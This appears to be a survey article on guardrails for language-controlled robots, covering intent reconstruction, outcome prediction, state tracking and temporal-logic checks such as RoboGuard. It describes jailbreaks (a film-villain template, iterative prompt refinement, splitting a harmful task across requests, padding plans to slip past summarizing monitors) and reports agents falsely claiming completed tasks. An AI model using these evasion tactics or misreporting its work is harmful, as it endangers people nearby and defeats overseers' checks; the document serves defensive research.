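# Checking robot commands by reconstructing their intent and predicting their outcome before execution

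## How robots turn language into motion, and where a check can be placed

A language-controlled robot takes instructions in ordinary words, and a large AI model, rather than a programmer, chooses the movements that carry them out. Researchers call such a robot, whether real or simulated, an embodied agent.

For decades, programmers wrote out every movement of an industrial robot, so everybody knew in advance where the arm would go, and a cage or a laser tripwire kept people out of its way. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, points out that this arrangement fails once a model plans the movements on the spot, because there is no known path to build the cage around. Something therefore has to inspect the movements after the model has chosen them and before the motors turn. This is usually called a guardrail, a separate module that inspects an agent's input, plan or actions and can block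 or change them.

The simplest guardrails classify the user's words. More ambitious ones assess the commands to the robot, through intent reconstruction or outcome prediction. Intent reconstruction infers the goal of a sequence of commands and states it in plain language. Outcome prediction computes or estimates the state of the world that a command would bring about. Researchers have already jailbroken language-controlled robots, using crafted prompts to get dangerous actions out of models with safety training. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that such robots need layered guardrails that take account of context.

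### From a sentence to the motors

Suppose someone asks a robot for a bottle of water from the kitchen. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of the request into planning, translation, execution and feedback. The planner is a language model that breaks the request into steps, which together form the plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early systems of this kind, in which the robot had a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a location or grabbing an object, and the model arranged them into a sequence.

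Translation turns each step into primitive actions, the smallest commands the robot's interface accepts, such as grasp, move to a position, or rotate the wrist. A vision system has located the bottle, and the command identifies it only by a set of coordinates. A motor controller then converts the target position into an angle for each joint and drives the motors toward those angles, correcting many times a second. Cameras record the result and send it to the planner, which can retry a failed grasp or change the remaining steps.

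Besides choosing from a skill library, a language model can write control code or direct a separate low-level controller, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a technical report on an entry in a simulated household-robot contest. The team assigned 14 of its tasks to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had solved some that the team's own trained controller could not. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) study agents that write code to control a robot arm. At every step, the agent takes a camera image, reads the output of its software tools, writes a short program and runs it on the robot.

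Google's *Task orchestration*, a guide for developers working with the Gemini Robotics ER models, has a small example that shows how an instruction's words are lost when it becomes robot commands. The prompt describes a blue block and an orange bowl and asks the model to put the block in the bowl. The model can call two functions: one moves the arm to an x and a y coordinate, either high above the table or down at its surface, and the other opens or closes the gripper. The sample run consists of nine calls: the gripper opens, the arm moves to 160, 440, the arm lowers, the gripper closes, the arm lifts, the arm moves to −250, 60, the arm lowers, the gripper opens, and the arm lifts again. Neither the block nor the bowl appears in these calls, so if a lit candle stood where the bowl was, the same calls would drop the block on the flame.

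### Models that skip the middle

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot motion directly. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) explain that developers start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it further on robot data until it produces actions. Most recent VLAs for handling objects output action chunks, which are short sequences of low-level motor commands, often about a second long, generated all at once. Kadam and Parsa write the model as a policy π(A_t | o_t), where o_t contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own joints at time t, and A_t = [a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}] is the chunk of the next H actions.

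Anyone inserting a check has to account for the model's speed. π0, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, computes a chunk of actions in 73 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card and controls a robot at up to 50 commands a second. There may also be no plan between the instruction and the robot commands for a guardrail to read. Such models also have no way to decline an instruction. The VLAs tested in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) output only actions, so any refusal has to come from a module outside them.

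Many current systems put a planner back on top. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced in July, a reasoning model observes the room and plans the steps, and a VLA turns them into motor control. Kadam and Parsa write designs of this layered type as a product of two policies:

π(A_t | o_{0:t}) = π_low(A_t | I_t, q_t, z_t) · π_high(z_t | I_{0:t}, ℓ_t)

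The upper policy maps the images so far, I_{0:t}, and the instruction, ℓ_t, to an intermediate output, z_t, which can be a short phrase describing a subtask, a path drawn on the image, or a picture of the goal. The lower policy maps z_t, the current image and the joint readings, q_t, to motion. It does not receive the instruction, so anything the instruction revealed about the reason for the task is lost unless the upper policy includes it in z_t.

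Still, a guardrail can inspect z_t, while a single-network VLA usually offers nothing similar to inspect. But z_t may not be reliable. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot's stated reasoning can contradict its executed behavior, and that a robot can crush the chips even when its plan to pick up the bag is sensible.

### The same motion in a different scene

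Each stage of the pipeline adds physical detail and drops meaning. The user's sentence usually contains the object's name and sometimes the reason for the request, but no positions. The final commands contain exact positions instead of the name and reason. A filter that classifies wording therefore has less information to use the later it is placed in the pipeline, and a user who types low-level commands directly skips the stages where it would have the most.

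Take a robot arm that receives three commands: grasp object 7, move to a given position, rotate the wrist 110 degrees. There is nothing in them for a text filter to catch. Now add the scene. Object 7 is a kettle of hot water, and the position is above a seated person. Assume the gripper holds the kettle from the side, so that turning the wrist tips it. At 110 degrees the kettle is past horizontal and the water is coming out. (Had the gripper taken the kettle from above, the same 110 degrees could simply have spun it on the spot. Even the physical effect of the command depends on facts outside the command.)

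Barez argues that chatbot safety carries over badly to robots because the safety of a motion depends on the robot's surroundings. A chatbot shouldn't output a bomb recipe no matter who asks, but a robot can tilt and move a kettle in exactly the same way over a mug or a child's hand. Huang and colleagues give a simpler example, the command "move forward", which is fine in open space but catastrophic near a cliff.

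Sun and Zhang formalize this. Let I be the instruction, K the agent's general knowledge and O its observation of the scene, and let h equal 1 when the information in brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out I is unsafe. An openly harmful instruction has h(I, K) = 1. In the cases they call environment-grounded, h(I, K) = 0 but h(I, K, O) = 1. For instance, turning on an induction cooker is usually safe, but not if the pot on it is empty. A better text classifier would not catch this, because the instruction doesn't mention that the pot is empty.

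Knowing the scene may not be enough either. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, define safety for a command, a scene and a user taken together. One of their sample commands is to bring hot coffee to the speaker's daughter, and whether that is safe surely depends on her age. They also borrow a distinction from an international standard for machine safety. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to it, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. They call a command safe if no state along its execution is a foreseeable hazardous situation. The kettle commands fail this definition at the second step, before any water falls, because a kettle of hot water over someone's lap already exposes the person to a hazard. Because the situation must be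 foreseeable, the definition covers only dangers that a person or a model has managed to identify.

A check that looks only at wording can miss harmful requests in two ways. A disguised effect is a request whose wording hides the physical harm that carrying it out would cause. In Sun and Zhang's example, the agent must turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. The kettle commands are also disguised effects. A disguised purpose is a request for an ordinary act whose harm lies in why someone wants it or whom it will affect. Karne and Balaji's example is putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Text filters mostly let this type of request through when the user only implies the harm.

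The difference matters a good deal for outcome prediction. A perfect simulation of the switch ends in a scorched desk if it runs long enough, while one of the other request ends with cream cheese in a bowl. A longer simulation of that request would in principle include the dog, but the dog may be in another room, and Karne and Balaji note that the relevant context may not be visible in the scene at all.

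### Three places for a check

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, sort guardrails by whether they intervene at the perception, planning or control stage. These stages correspond to checks before planning, on the finished plan, and before each action.

A check made before planning can use the instruction, usually along with a camera image or a description of the room, and perhaps some facts about the user. SafeGate, a system by Obi and colleagues, works at this point. A language model lists the hazards it finds in the command, the surroundings and the user's circumstances. Fixed rules then authorize the command, reject it, or defer to a human because something important is unknown. The robot hasn't moved yet, so stopping does little harm. But there is also no plan to inspect, so the check has to cover whatever the planner might plausibly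 do with the command.

A check on the finished plan can examine the whole sequence, which matters because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Grasping a kettle and rotating a wrist are each fine, for example, but in sequence they can pour out hot water. The check has to wait for the planner to finish, and it requires a complete plan to exist before the robot acts. In Google's block-and-bowl example, the program executes function calls as the model issues them and requests more until the model stops, so the arm may start moving before there is a complete plan. A single-network VLA outputs only the next chunk of actions.

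A check made just before each action can use the current camera image and the exact numbers in the command, and it doesn't have to predict how earlier steps will turn out. Wang and colleagues say this stage offers the richest context. However, at 50 commands a second, checking every command leaves only 20 milliseconds per check, though checking whole chunks allows longer. The check can also detect a problem late. In the kettle example, the grasp passes and the move may well pass, so if the alarm comes only at the rotation, the arm stops with hot water over the person's lap. That is much better than pouring the water, but it isn't a safe place to stop.

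A designer can use more than one of these. Kim and colleagues propose one gate that screens plans and another that filters motor commands, because a filter for collisions and forces cannot detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous in context, while a module that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. Both weaknesses are real, but this is a position paper that argues for the architecture without measuring how well it works.

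### The general scheme

Kim and colleagues split their guardrail into a layer that monitors and evaluates risk and a layer that intervenes. For defenses that reconstruct intent or predict outcomes, a slightly finer division into four parts is more useful:

1. Estimate the state. Which objects are present, where are they, what condition are they in, and who is nearby? For the kettle commands, this part has to establish that object 7 is a kettle, that it contains hot water, and that someone is sitting under the target position.
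2. Reconstruct or predict. Intent reconstruction yields a sentence about what the commands are for. Outcome prediction yields a future state, such as water on a person.
3. Judge the sentence or the predicted state against some standard of harm, which may be a list of rules or another model's assessment.
4. Allow the commands, revise them, or stop.

Mistakes in the first part carry over undetected into the rest. If the vision system labels the kettle a vase, an otherwise flawless prediction shows an empty vase tipping over, and the judge approves the command. The sensors cannot detect some facts at all. Sinha and colleagues mention spoiled milk, which a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect before serving it. Similarly, an ordinary camera image of a kettle does not show the temperature of the water.

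The defenses differ most in the second part. Sun and Zhang write the physical world as a function T that takes the current state and the agent's action and gives the next state, s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). Outcome prediction needs a stand-in for T that can run before the robot acts. This is called a world model, and it can be built by hand or learned from data by a network. A rollout is a step-by-step simulation of a plan inside a world model. Intent reconstruction does not use T, but it relies on the commands making sense to a reader who knows what the objects are.

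In the fourth part, revision usually means replanning, in which the guardrail returns the violation to the planner and the planner tries again. Wang and colleagues observe that replanning can save a useful task that a hard block would have ended, but that it adds delay and may still produce an unsafe plan after several attempts. Stopping also needs some thought, because a robot may be holding something mid-task. For the arm with the kettle, a sensible stop includes moving the kettle away from the person and setting it down, and somebody has to check that short plan too.

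## Recovering the intent of a command sequence

The guardrail reconstructs intent by giving a language model the robot's plan, or the planner's code, without the user's wording, and prompting it to describe what carrying out the plan or code would achieve. A judge, which can be the same model in a fresh conversation, then decides whether a robot should do that. The judge isn't given the original request, so a cover story in it, such as "it's only a film prop" or "it's a safety drill", can't affect the decision.

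### The method's origin in chatbots

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposed this kind of defense for text models. An attacker can keep rewriting a jailbreak prompt until the model complies, but the answer is harder to manipulate because the model writes it. If the jailbreak worked, the harmful material usually appears plainly in the answer. The defense therefore ignores the original prompt and infers a prompt from the answer.

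Let S be the user's prompt, M the chatbot, and B a second language model that does the guessing. The algorithm has four steps:

1. M answers the prompt, giving O = M(S). If O is already a refusal, the user gets a fixed refusal message.
2. B reads O alone and infers a request that could have produced it, S′ = B(O). Its instructions tell it to give the most harmful request if several would fit.
3. The defense checks that S′ fits O, using the average log-probability that M assigns to the first words of O when given S′. If the fit is too poor, the defense discards S′ and the user gets O.
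4. M answers S′. If M refuses, the user gets the refusal message. Otherwise the user gets O unchanged.

In one example, the attacker told GPT-3.5 to play a criminal mastermind planning the heist of the century, and it produced a plan. B inferred the request "Steal from a high-value target" from that plan, and GPT-3.5 refused it. Step 4 doesn't require training a classifier, because it relies on the chatbot's existing tendency to refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

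Backtranslation greatly increased the share of attacks that models withstood in tests on 50 harmful requests. For attacks that append an optimized string of characters to the prompt, the share rose from 8% to 98% for Vicuna-13B, a model with weak safety training. For PAIR, an attack in which another model repeatedly refines the prompt, it rose from 36% to 88% for GPT-3.5, or to 76% when PAIR refined its prompts against the defended system. The lowest rate with backtranslation was 56%, for Vicuna under that same version of PAIR. These rates somewhat overstate the defense's success, because GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10 and any score below 10 counted as a successful defense.

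Wang, Bai and colleagues report several ways the defense can fail. B may miss the harmful intent, or may be unable to read an answer written in cipher. The defense doesn't help a model without safety training, because such a model won't refuse S′. B can also misdescribe a harmless answer and cause a needless refusal. Step 3 is a filter meant to prevent this. The rated quality of Vicuna's answers to ordinary questions fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10 without the filter, and to 6.34 with it. The time per ordinary answer rose from 42 to 87 seconds, but cutting off M's second answer after 20 tokens reduced it to 50.

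Backtranslation in this form is now mostly of historical interest. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested it on two small open models against newer attacks. It stopped an average of 85.5% of attacks on one model and 75.1% on the other, but only 66.9% and 59.4% when the attack disguised the request and had the model reassemble it. It also refused 37 and 57 harmless questions that sounded bad, such as how best to steal a car in a video game. The paper's own method interrupts the model as it writes, appends "Note that this is", and measures how likely the model is to continue with "illegal and unethical". This method stopped 95.1% and 98.2% of attacks, with 18 and 11 needless refusals. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports that backtranslation mostly fails when an attacker spreads the harm over several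 turns of conversation.

Other successors also state the intent, but they return to inferring it from the prompt, so they again depend on words the attacker chose. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains a model to state the intention behind an instruction before answering it. *SAID* (2025) extracts the core intents from a prompt, tries each one on the model, and rejects the prompt if the model refuses any of them. Both are defenses for text models.

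### Why a robot's plan needs a map

To summarize a robot's bare identifiers and coordinates, the guardrail has to look them up in a scene map, a record of which objects are in the room, where they are and what condition they are in. A chatbot's heist plan doesn't need this step because its intent is recognizable from the text.

For the earlier kettle commands, the map might list object 7 as a kettle of water at 90 °C and show a seated person under the target position.

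| Command | Summary without the map | Summary with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp object 7 | Pick something up | Pick up a kettle of very hot water |
| Move to the position | Carry it somewhere | Hold the kettle above a seated person |
| Rotate the wrist 110 degrees | Turn it | Tip the kettle past horizontal |
| Whole plan | Move an object and turn it | Pour very hot water on a person |

The summary written without the map is accurate but useless, because it fits making tea, watering a fern and emptying a bin. Telling the model to give the most harmful reading, as in backtranslation, would make matters worse, because almost any plan made of bare numbers has a harmful reading and the guardrail would stop nearly every plan.

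A summary made with the map is only as accurate as the map's entries. If the map omits the water's temperature, the plan looks like a prank. If it omits the person, the robot seems about to ruin an armchair, and a judge might still stop it, but for the wrong reason. These summaries all read equally well, so a fluent summary isn't evidence that the map was right.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for household agents built around this dependence. One of its actions is Wipe(StoveBurner_1, Cloth_1), which is safe or hazardous depending on the burner's listed temperature and whether it is on. The best of nine language models classified 92.6% of 1,000 such cases correctly. A working guardrail would probably score lower, because the models received a complete written list of objects and properties, whereas a real robot has to build its map from sensors. *Refusals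 That Bend* (2026) describes a set of tasks across 26 kinds of environment in which neither the instruction nor the scene reveals the danger on its own.

The original argument for backtranslation is also weaker for robots. It assumed that the attacker controls the prompt and the model controls the response, but an attacker can dictate a robot's actions more or less directly. Wang and colleagues cite an attack called Blindfold, which rewrites a malicious goal as action-level instructions that look benign, so the plan is partly the attacker's own text. However, the attacker usually can't choose the room. To scald someone, the robot has to bring the kettle over that person, and a model with an accurate map can detect that no matter who wrote the commands. So for robots, much of the protection comes from the map and less from hiding the wording.

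Step 4 needs changing too. A VLA has no way to refuse, so the reconstructed intent has to go to a language model. Some evidence from robots suggests this could work even if the same model is driving the arm. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot arm on three household tasks with a hazard in each, such as putting vitamins in the kids' snack bowl. It refused none of 15 trials and completed the harm in four. When the same model was shown the camera frames and asked before the first motion whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 trials, and it flagged none of the harmless controls. The study covers only three tasks, and its check reads the user's instruction rather than a reconstructed intent. Still, it suggests that a model can judge a request well but not apply that judgment while controlling the arm.

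Hiding the wording of a request removes honest evidence of intent along with cover stories. Karne and Balaji found that human annotators recognized the intent in most requests that only implied harm. The wording conveyed that intent, and the plan alone may not. In their dog-poisoning example, the plan shows only cream cheese being put into a bowl.

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a parallel case with agents that operate computers. An agent was told to stealthily copy someone's pictures into a folder so they could be uploaded later without authorization. A monitor that read only the commands, which made a folder and copied image files into it, judged them harmless. A monitor that also read the agent's reasoning, which included the word "stealthily", flagged the task. A designer therefore has good reason to keep a separate check on the user's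 wording alongside intent reconstruction.

### Putting code and motion into words

If the planner writes code, the summarizing model has more information, but some of it is untrustworthy. The planner or the user chose the wording of a function name like serve_tea or a comment that the armchair is empty, so it can mislead the summarizer just as the original request can. The guardrail should strip comments and replace names before it asks for a summary. Code can also branch, so a summary of only the expected branch may omit a harmful one.

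Roboticists already have tools for describing motion, mostly for producing training data. *CLAW* (2026) uses templates to turn motion settings into sentences such as "Walk forward for 3.0 seconds", which describe the body's movement exactly but don't give its purpose. *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025) gives a vision-language model every twentieth camera frame of a recorded task, along with the robot's joint angles and hand position. The model captions each image, combines the captions into descriptions of short motions, and then writes one caption for the whole task.

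These captions leave out important safety details. *NarrativeFlow* (2026) prompts its captioning model to describe the object's starting position, path, final position and any change of state, and to omit background elements that stay the same. That is sensible for training a robot, but the caption would omit a person sitting still beneath the kettle. *TriMotion* (2026), which concerns camera movements and not robots, prompts its model to avoid quantities such as meters and degrees. A caption of the kettle plan written that way would not distinguish tilting the wrist 10 degrees from rotating it 110. A guardrail must instead prompt its model to include every person near the path, moving or not, and every quantity that determines whether something spills, burns or falls.

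Captioning tools also need a recording, which doesn't exist before execution. The guardrail must either derive the positions from the commands and the map or, as some systems do, generate the future images and caption them.

Finally, the plan being summarized may not match the motion that follows. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (2026) examines commercial robots in which a large model interprets what the user says and a smaller one selects a skill to execute. Mismatches arise at both points. The large model can infer from a casual remark about music that the user wants a performance, and the robot dances. The smaller model has to fit the large model's output to a short list of built-in skills. A summary of the large model's output can therefore be accurate and still describe something the robot will not do. Summarizing the last readable stage is safer, even though that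 stage contains the least meaning and needs the map the most.

### One step, the whole plan, or everything so far

A guardrail can judge each step separately. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a benchmark for embodied agents, defines harm at this level. An instruction I with plan Π(I) is unsafe if

∃ a ∈ Π(I) such that harm(a, x) > τ_x,

where x is a person, an object or the robot itself, and τ_x is the amount of harm that is tolerable for x. The function harm takes an action and a possible victim. It has no input for what the robot did earlier, so the wrist rotation counts as harmful only if the word "action" covers the kettle in the gripper and the person below it.

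A camera image can supply much of that situation. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGuard*, trained a guardrail that takes one image and one proposed action and outputs whether the action is risky, what type of risk it is, and which arrangement of objects causes it. For example, watering a plant is risky if there is a power strip underneath it, but moving the power strip away is fine. Their training data varies the hazard and the action independently, so that the model doesn't learn to label every action as risky when a power strip is present. A guardrail like this has a fair chance of flagging the kettle's rotation as risky when the image shows the kettle above someone.

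But it has no memory. If the robot boiled the kettle under an earlier instruction, the record of past actions may be the only way to tell that the water is hot. Some hazards don't come from any single action. *RoboSafe* (2025) calls these temporal risks and gives the example of a hot stove that stays on for too long. Turning the stove on was reasonable, and the fault is that the robot never turned it off.

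Judging the whole plan can in principle catch both the combination and the omission, but it is harder because there is more to keep track of. In the second half of their benchmark, Farag and colleagues had models write plans for household tasks in scenes with 96 objects and 12 potential hazards on average. About seven of those hazards arise after the task is done, such as a burner left on. Gemini 3 Pro, which recognized 99.2% of unsafe single actions, completed the task safely 78.2% of the time, and every other model stayed below 65%. Writing a safe plan is more demanding than judging one, so these figures don't measure plan-level judgment directly, but they do show that a model can recognize single hazards and still lose track of some when there are a dozen.

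A more direct comparison comes from software agents that call tools, not from robots. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on complete runs and on single steps, scoring them by F1, a measure that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms. AgentDoG, a guard built to assess full runs, beat the general model it was built from on complete runs, 77.8 to 63.3, but lost to it on single steps, 61.1 to 69.2. It was also heavily biased toward blocking, correctly classifying 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. Their own guard receives the user's request, the history so far and the next proposed action. They trained it on pairs of runs that are identical up to the risky step and then diverge, and it scored 83.3 on complete runs and 84.1 on single steps. These results suggest that a guard that judges a robot's whole plans well may not judge its single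 motions well.

Wang and colleagues ran the same text classifiers on the user's instruction to a robot and on the robot's finished plan, and measured the bypass rate, the share of harmful episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. Against instructions reworded to sound innocent, the classifier Llama Guard 3 Vision had a bypass rate of 67% when it checked instructions and 48% when it checked plans, as we would expect if reconstructing intent helps. Against RoboPAIR, an attack that refines its prompt over many rounds, its bypass rate was 15% for instructions and 41% for plans. Another classifier, EMBGuard, had a lower bypass rate when it checked instructions in the first attack and plans in the second. Neither classifier first restated what the plan was for, so the experiment didn't test the full method, but it suggests that merely giving a classifier the plan doesn't reliably improve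 its performance.

Even a monitor that judges each plan perfectly can miss harm that is spread over several instructions. Suppose a user asks the robot to boil the kettle, then to hold it over the armchair, and then to rotate its wrist 110 degrees. The third plan contains only a rotation, but carrying it out could pour boiling water on someone sitting in the chair. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which deals with text and tool agents, describes how a user can split a harmful task into sub-requests that are harmful only in combination. The user can also give each sub-request to a different agent. No single agent's record then contains the harm, and a monitor can combine records only from agents that the same operator controls. This problem would arise in a kitchen with two robots from different companies. For computer agents, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed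 Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses such splitting with a monitor that carries information across sessions.

Harm can also accumulate without an attacker. For example, a user who has forgotten that a kettle is boiling can give an innocent instruction that leads to harm. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on robots, argues that a robot must maintain its record of the world across successive tasks because it needs that record to interpret and plan the next one.

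### Keeping a running summary

A robot that works all day produces far more commands than a model can usefully reread before each motion, so a cumulative monitor has to compress them. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for computer agents in two stages. A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that cover the user's intent and any real-world outcome. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. One request to click a button on a website could be routine testing, but a long series of them may come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

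Tian and colleagues tried the same strategy on monitors for harmful computer tasks. The monitors detected 77% on average, and hierarchical summaries improved that by up to 13%. Anthropic's version produces reports for human reviewers after the fact. A robot's guardrail would face a much tighter constraint, because it would have to update its summary with each new plan and judge the result before the robot moves.

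Every summary also omits details, and one of them may be the step that matters. For example, a 40-step plan that puts away dishes, wipes counters and, at step 23, lays a towel on a hot burner could reasonably be summarized as "tidies the kitchen", which leaves out the burner. An attacker can exploit this by padding a harmful plan with harmless steps, and researchers have measured this weakness.

Summarizing earlier summaries makes the problem worse. Reviewers judged 98% of Anthropic's interaction summaries complete enough to decide whether there was harm. If the other 2% leave out something important, and the omissions are independent, there is about an even chance of at least one such omission in 35 summaries (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49). A detail may also look trivial when it is summarized and become important later. For example, a summary might reduce "boiled the kettle" to "helped in the kitchen"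 a few instructions before the robot rotates its wrist to pour the water.

Citations could fix some of this. Sumers and colleagues have the model cite representative interactions so that reviewers can check its conclusions against the originals. A robot's guardrail could similarly require a step number for each claim in the summary and send every uncited step to a separate check, so that the towel at step 23 would not be overlooked.

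Letting the acting agent write the summary itself would be unwise. In *CURA* (2026), a study of an agent doing desktop tasks, 64 of 71 failed runs ended with the agent claiming that it had finished. Instead of relying on such claims, CURA runs a statistical test on the agent's behavior at every step, with a preset limit on false alarms. However, the test detects task failure, so it may not catch a robot that pours hot water on someone while doing everything it was told to do.

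Another remedy is to store the facts that must persist as separate entries instead of in prose. The guardrail can keep entries such as "the kettle is hot", "the burner is on" and "a person is in the armchair", and update them after each action. Each entry stays in the record through any number of unrelated actions, until an action or a new observation changes it.

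## Tracking states and checking them against explicit rules

A guardrail that stores facts such as "the kettle is hot" as separate entries can also calculate how a plan will change them. For each action, a designer writes down preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The next state is then

s_{t+1} = E(s_t, a_t),

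where s_t is the set of facts at step t, a_t is the action, and E applies the action's effects. E is a hand-built world model that works with statements instead of positions and forces. By applying it repeatedly, the guardrail can compute every state of a plan before the robot moves, and reject the plan if any state breaks a rule.

*SLoSa* (2026), a paper on small language models that plan robot tasks, defines a plan as executable if each state satisfies the preconditions of the next action. The plan achieves its goal if the last state satisfies the goal, and it is safe if the whole sequence of states, from s_0 to s_T, satisfies the safety constraints. A plan can therefore be executable and achieve its goal but still be unsafe. The verifier in *SLoSa* evaluates safety only for plans that pass the executability check, so a plan rejected as not executable could still cause harm. For example,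 it might scald someone at step 3 before failing at step 4 because a cup is missing.

### The kettle in three states

In the starting state, s_0, the kettle is on the counter and contains water at 90 °C, the gripper is empty, and someone is sitting under the target position.

| Command | Preconditions | Effects | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp object 7 | Gripper empty, object 7 in reach | Gripper holds object 7 | s_1: the robot holds a kettle of hot water |
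| Move to the position | Path clear | Held object moves with the gripper | s_2: the kettle is above a seated person |
| Rotate the wrist 110 degrees | Wrist can turn that far | A vessel held from the side empties onto whatever is below | s_3: hot water is on the person |

The plan breaks the rule "no hot water on a person" in s_3, so the guardrail rejects it while the kettle is still on the counter. The plan breaks a stricter rule, "no hot liquid above a person", in s_2, so that rule would also stop a plan that ends after the second command and leaves the kettle above the person.

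Language models can do some of the work of writing preconditions and effects for every action. In *TESS* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, a language model writes two short Python functions for each type of action. One checks whether the action is possible, and the other updates a graph of the objects in the scene. Asking the model to predict each new state directly would be slower, and the model might invent things. The functions may also contain mistakes, but people can read the code to look for them.

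The check also has to be separate from the planner. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) points out that a language model writes a plan as a sequence of actions and does not inherently simulate the states between them. *SafePlan* (2025) defines the same kinds of conditions, but it prompts a language model to reject the task if any of them fails. Although the conditions are exact, a language model still judges whether they are met.

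### "Never" and "not until"

Some rules concern the order of events, so a checker cannot tell from a single state whether a plan breaks them. Linear temporal logic is a notation for such rules. It adds operators to ordinary logic, including G for "at every step", F for "at some step, now or later" and U for "until". An exclamation mark means "not".

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, give examples of both kinds of rule:

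- "Never pick up phone" becomes G !is_grabbed(phone).
- "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes !is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer).

The U in the second formula requires the event after it to happen eventually, so a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone breaks the rule. A weaker operator, W, drops that requirement, and Yang and colleagues use it for similar rules elsewhere in the paper. A "not until" rule also stops applying permanently once the event has happened. For example, "don't hold the kettle over the armchair until the armchair is empty" stops applying the first time the person gets up, so it won't protect them when they sit down again. Protecting them every time requires an "always" rule, which says that at every step, if someone is in the armchair, the kettle is not above it.

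To check a plan against a formula, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose current state records the facts needed to apply the rule, such as whether the fish is in the freezer yet. Each step of the plan moves the automaton to a new state, and some moves count as violations.

In Yang and colleagues' system, a person writes the rules in English, a language model translates them into formulas, and an expert checks the translation. A monitor then tests each action the planner proposes. If the action would break a rule, the monitor blocks it, and a language model explains the problem to the planner, which tries again. They tested the system with GPT-4 as the planner on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. With expert-checked formulas, the robot obeyed the rules in every run. When the planner only had the rules in its prompt, it obeyed them in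 54% to 62% of runs. Without the expert's check, the monitored system scored 84% on simple rules about rooms and 94% on rules about objects, because some translations were wrong.

They then ran two tasks with up to ten rules on Spot, a four-legged robot. The monitored system again broke no rules and completed 98% of runs, while the planner with the rules in its prompt broke at least one rule in every run with more than five. The rules were arbitrary ("you can visit hallway at most three times"), so the experiments measured whether each system followed its rules, not whether the rules would prevent harm.

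### RoboGuard

Nobody can write a rule in advance for every object in every building, so RoboGuard, the system in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write most of the specific rules. A designer writes a few general rules in English, such as "do not harm others", and describes the functions the robot's planner can call. As the robot moves, its mapping software maintains a graph of the regions the robot can drive to and the objects it can reach from each. A language model reads the rules and the current graph, reasons through the rules one at a time, and writes constraints for that scene. If a person is at region 1, for example, it might write G(!goto(region_1)).

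Ravichandran and colleagues call the model that writes the constraints the "root-of-trust" because it never receives the user's prompt, so attacks in that prompt don't reach it. In one such attack, they told the planner that it was the villain robot in a superhero film and that none of this was real.

The second half of RoboGuard, control synthesis, uses no language model. A program joins the constraints into a single formula, φ_safe, converts it into an automaton and runs the planned actions through it. If the automaton accepts them, the plan goes ahead unchanged. If not, the paper's stated aim is to produce a plan that follows the user's wishes as far as the constraints allow, but the published algorithm discards the proposed plan and returns φ_safe alone. According to Wang and colleagues, a violation triggers replanning, so in practice the planner, rather than control synthesis, may recover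 the useful part of the task.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the output will satisfy φ_safe whatever the planner proposes. They add that safety therefore depends on whether φ_safe matches what the designer meant by safety.

RoboGuard's formulas refer to actions, not to the states those actions produce. RoboGuard checks the whole plan, but it never computes that the kettle will be above someone. To prevent this, the language model would itself have to predict the scald and write a constraint such as "never move to this position after grasping object 7".

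The simulated experiments used a GPT-4o-based planner and three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. The attackers sought seven harmful behaviors, including planting a bomb near someone, blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon and secretly watching a person. Each behavior had ten phrasings, and each phrasing ran in three randomized environments, for 210 trials per attack.

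| Attack | Harmful plans carried out, no guardrail | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Film-villain template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
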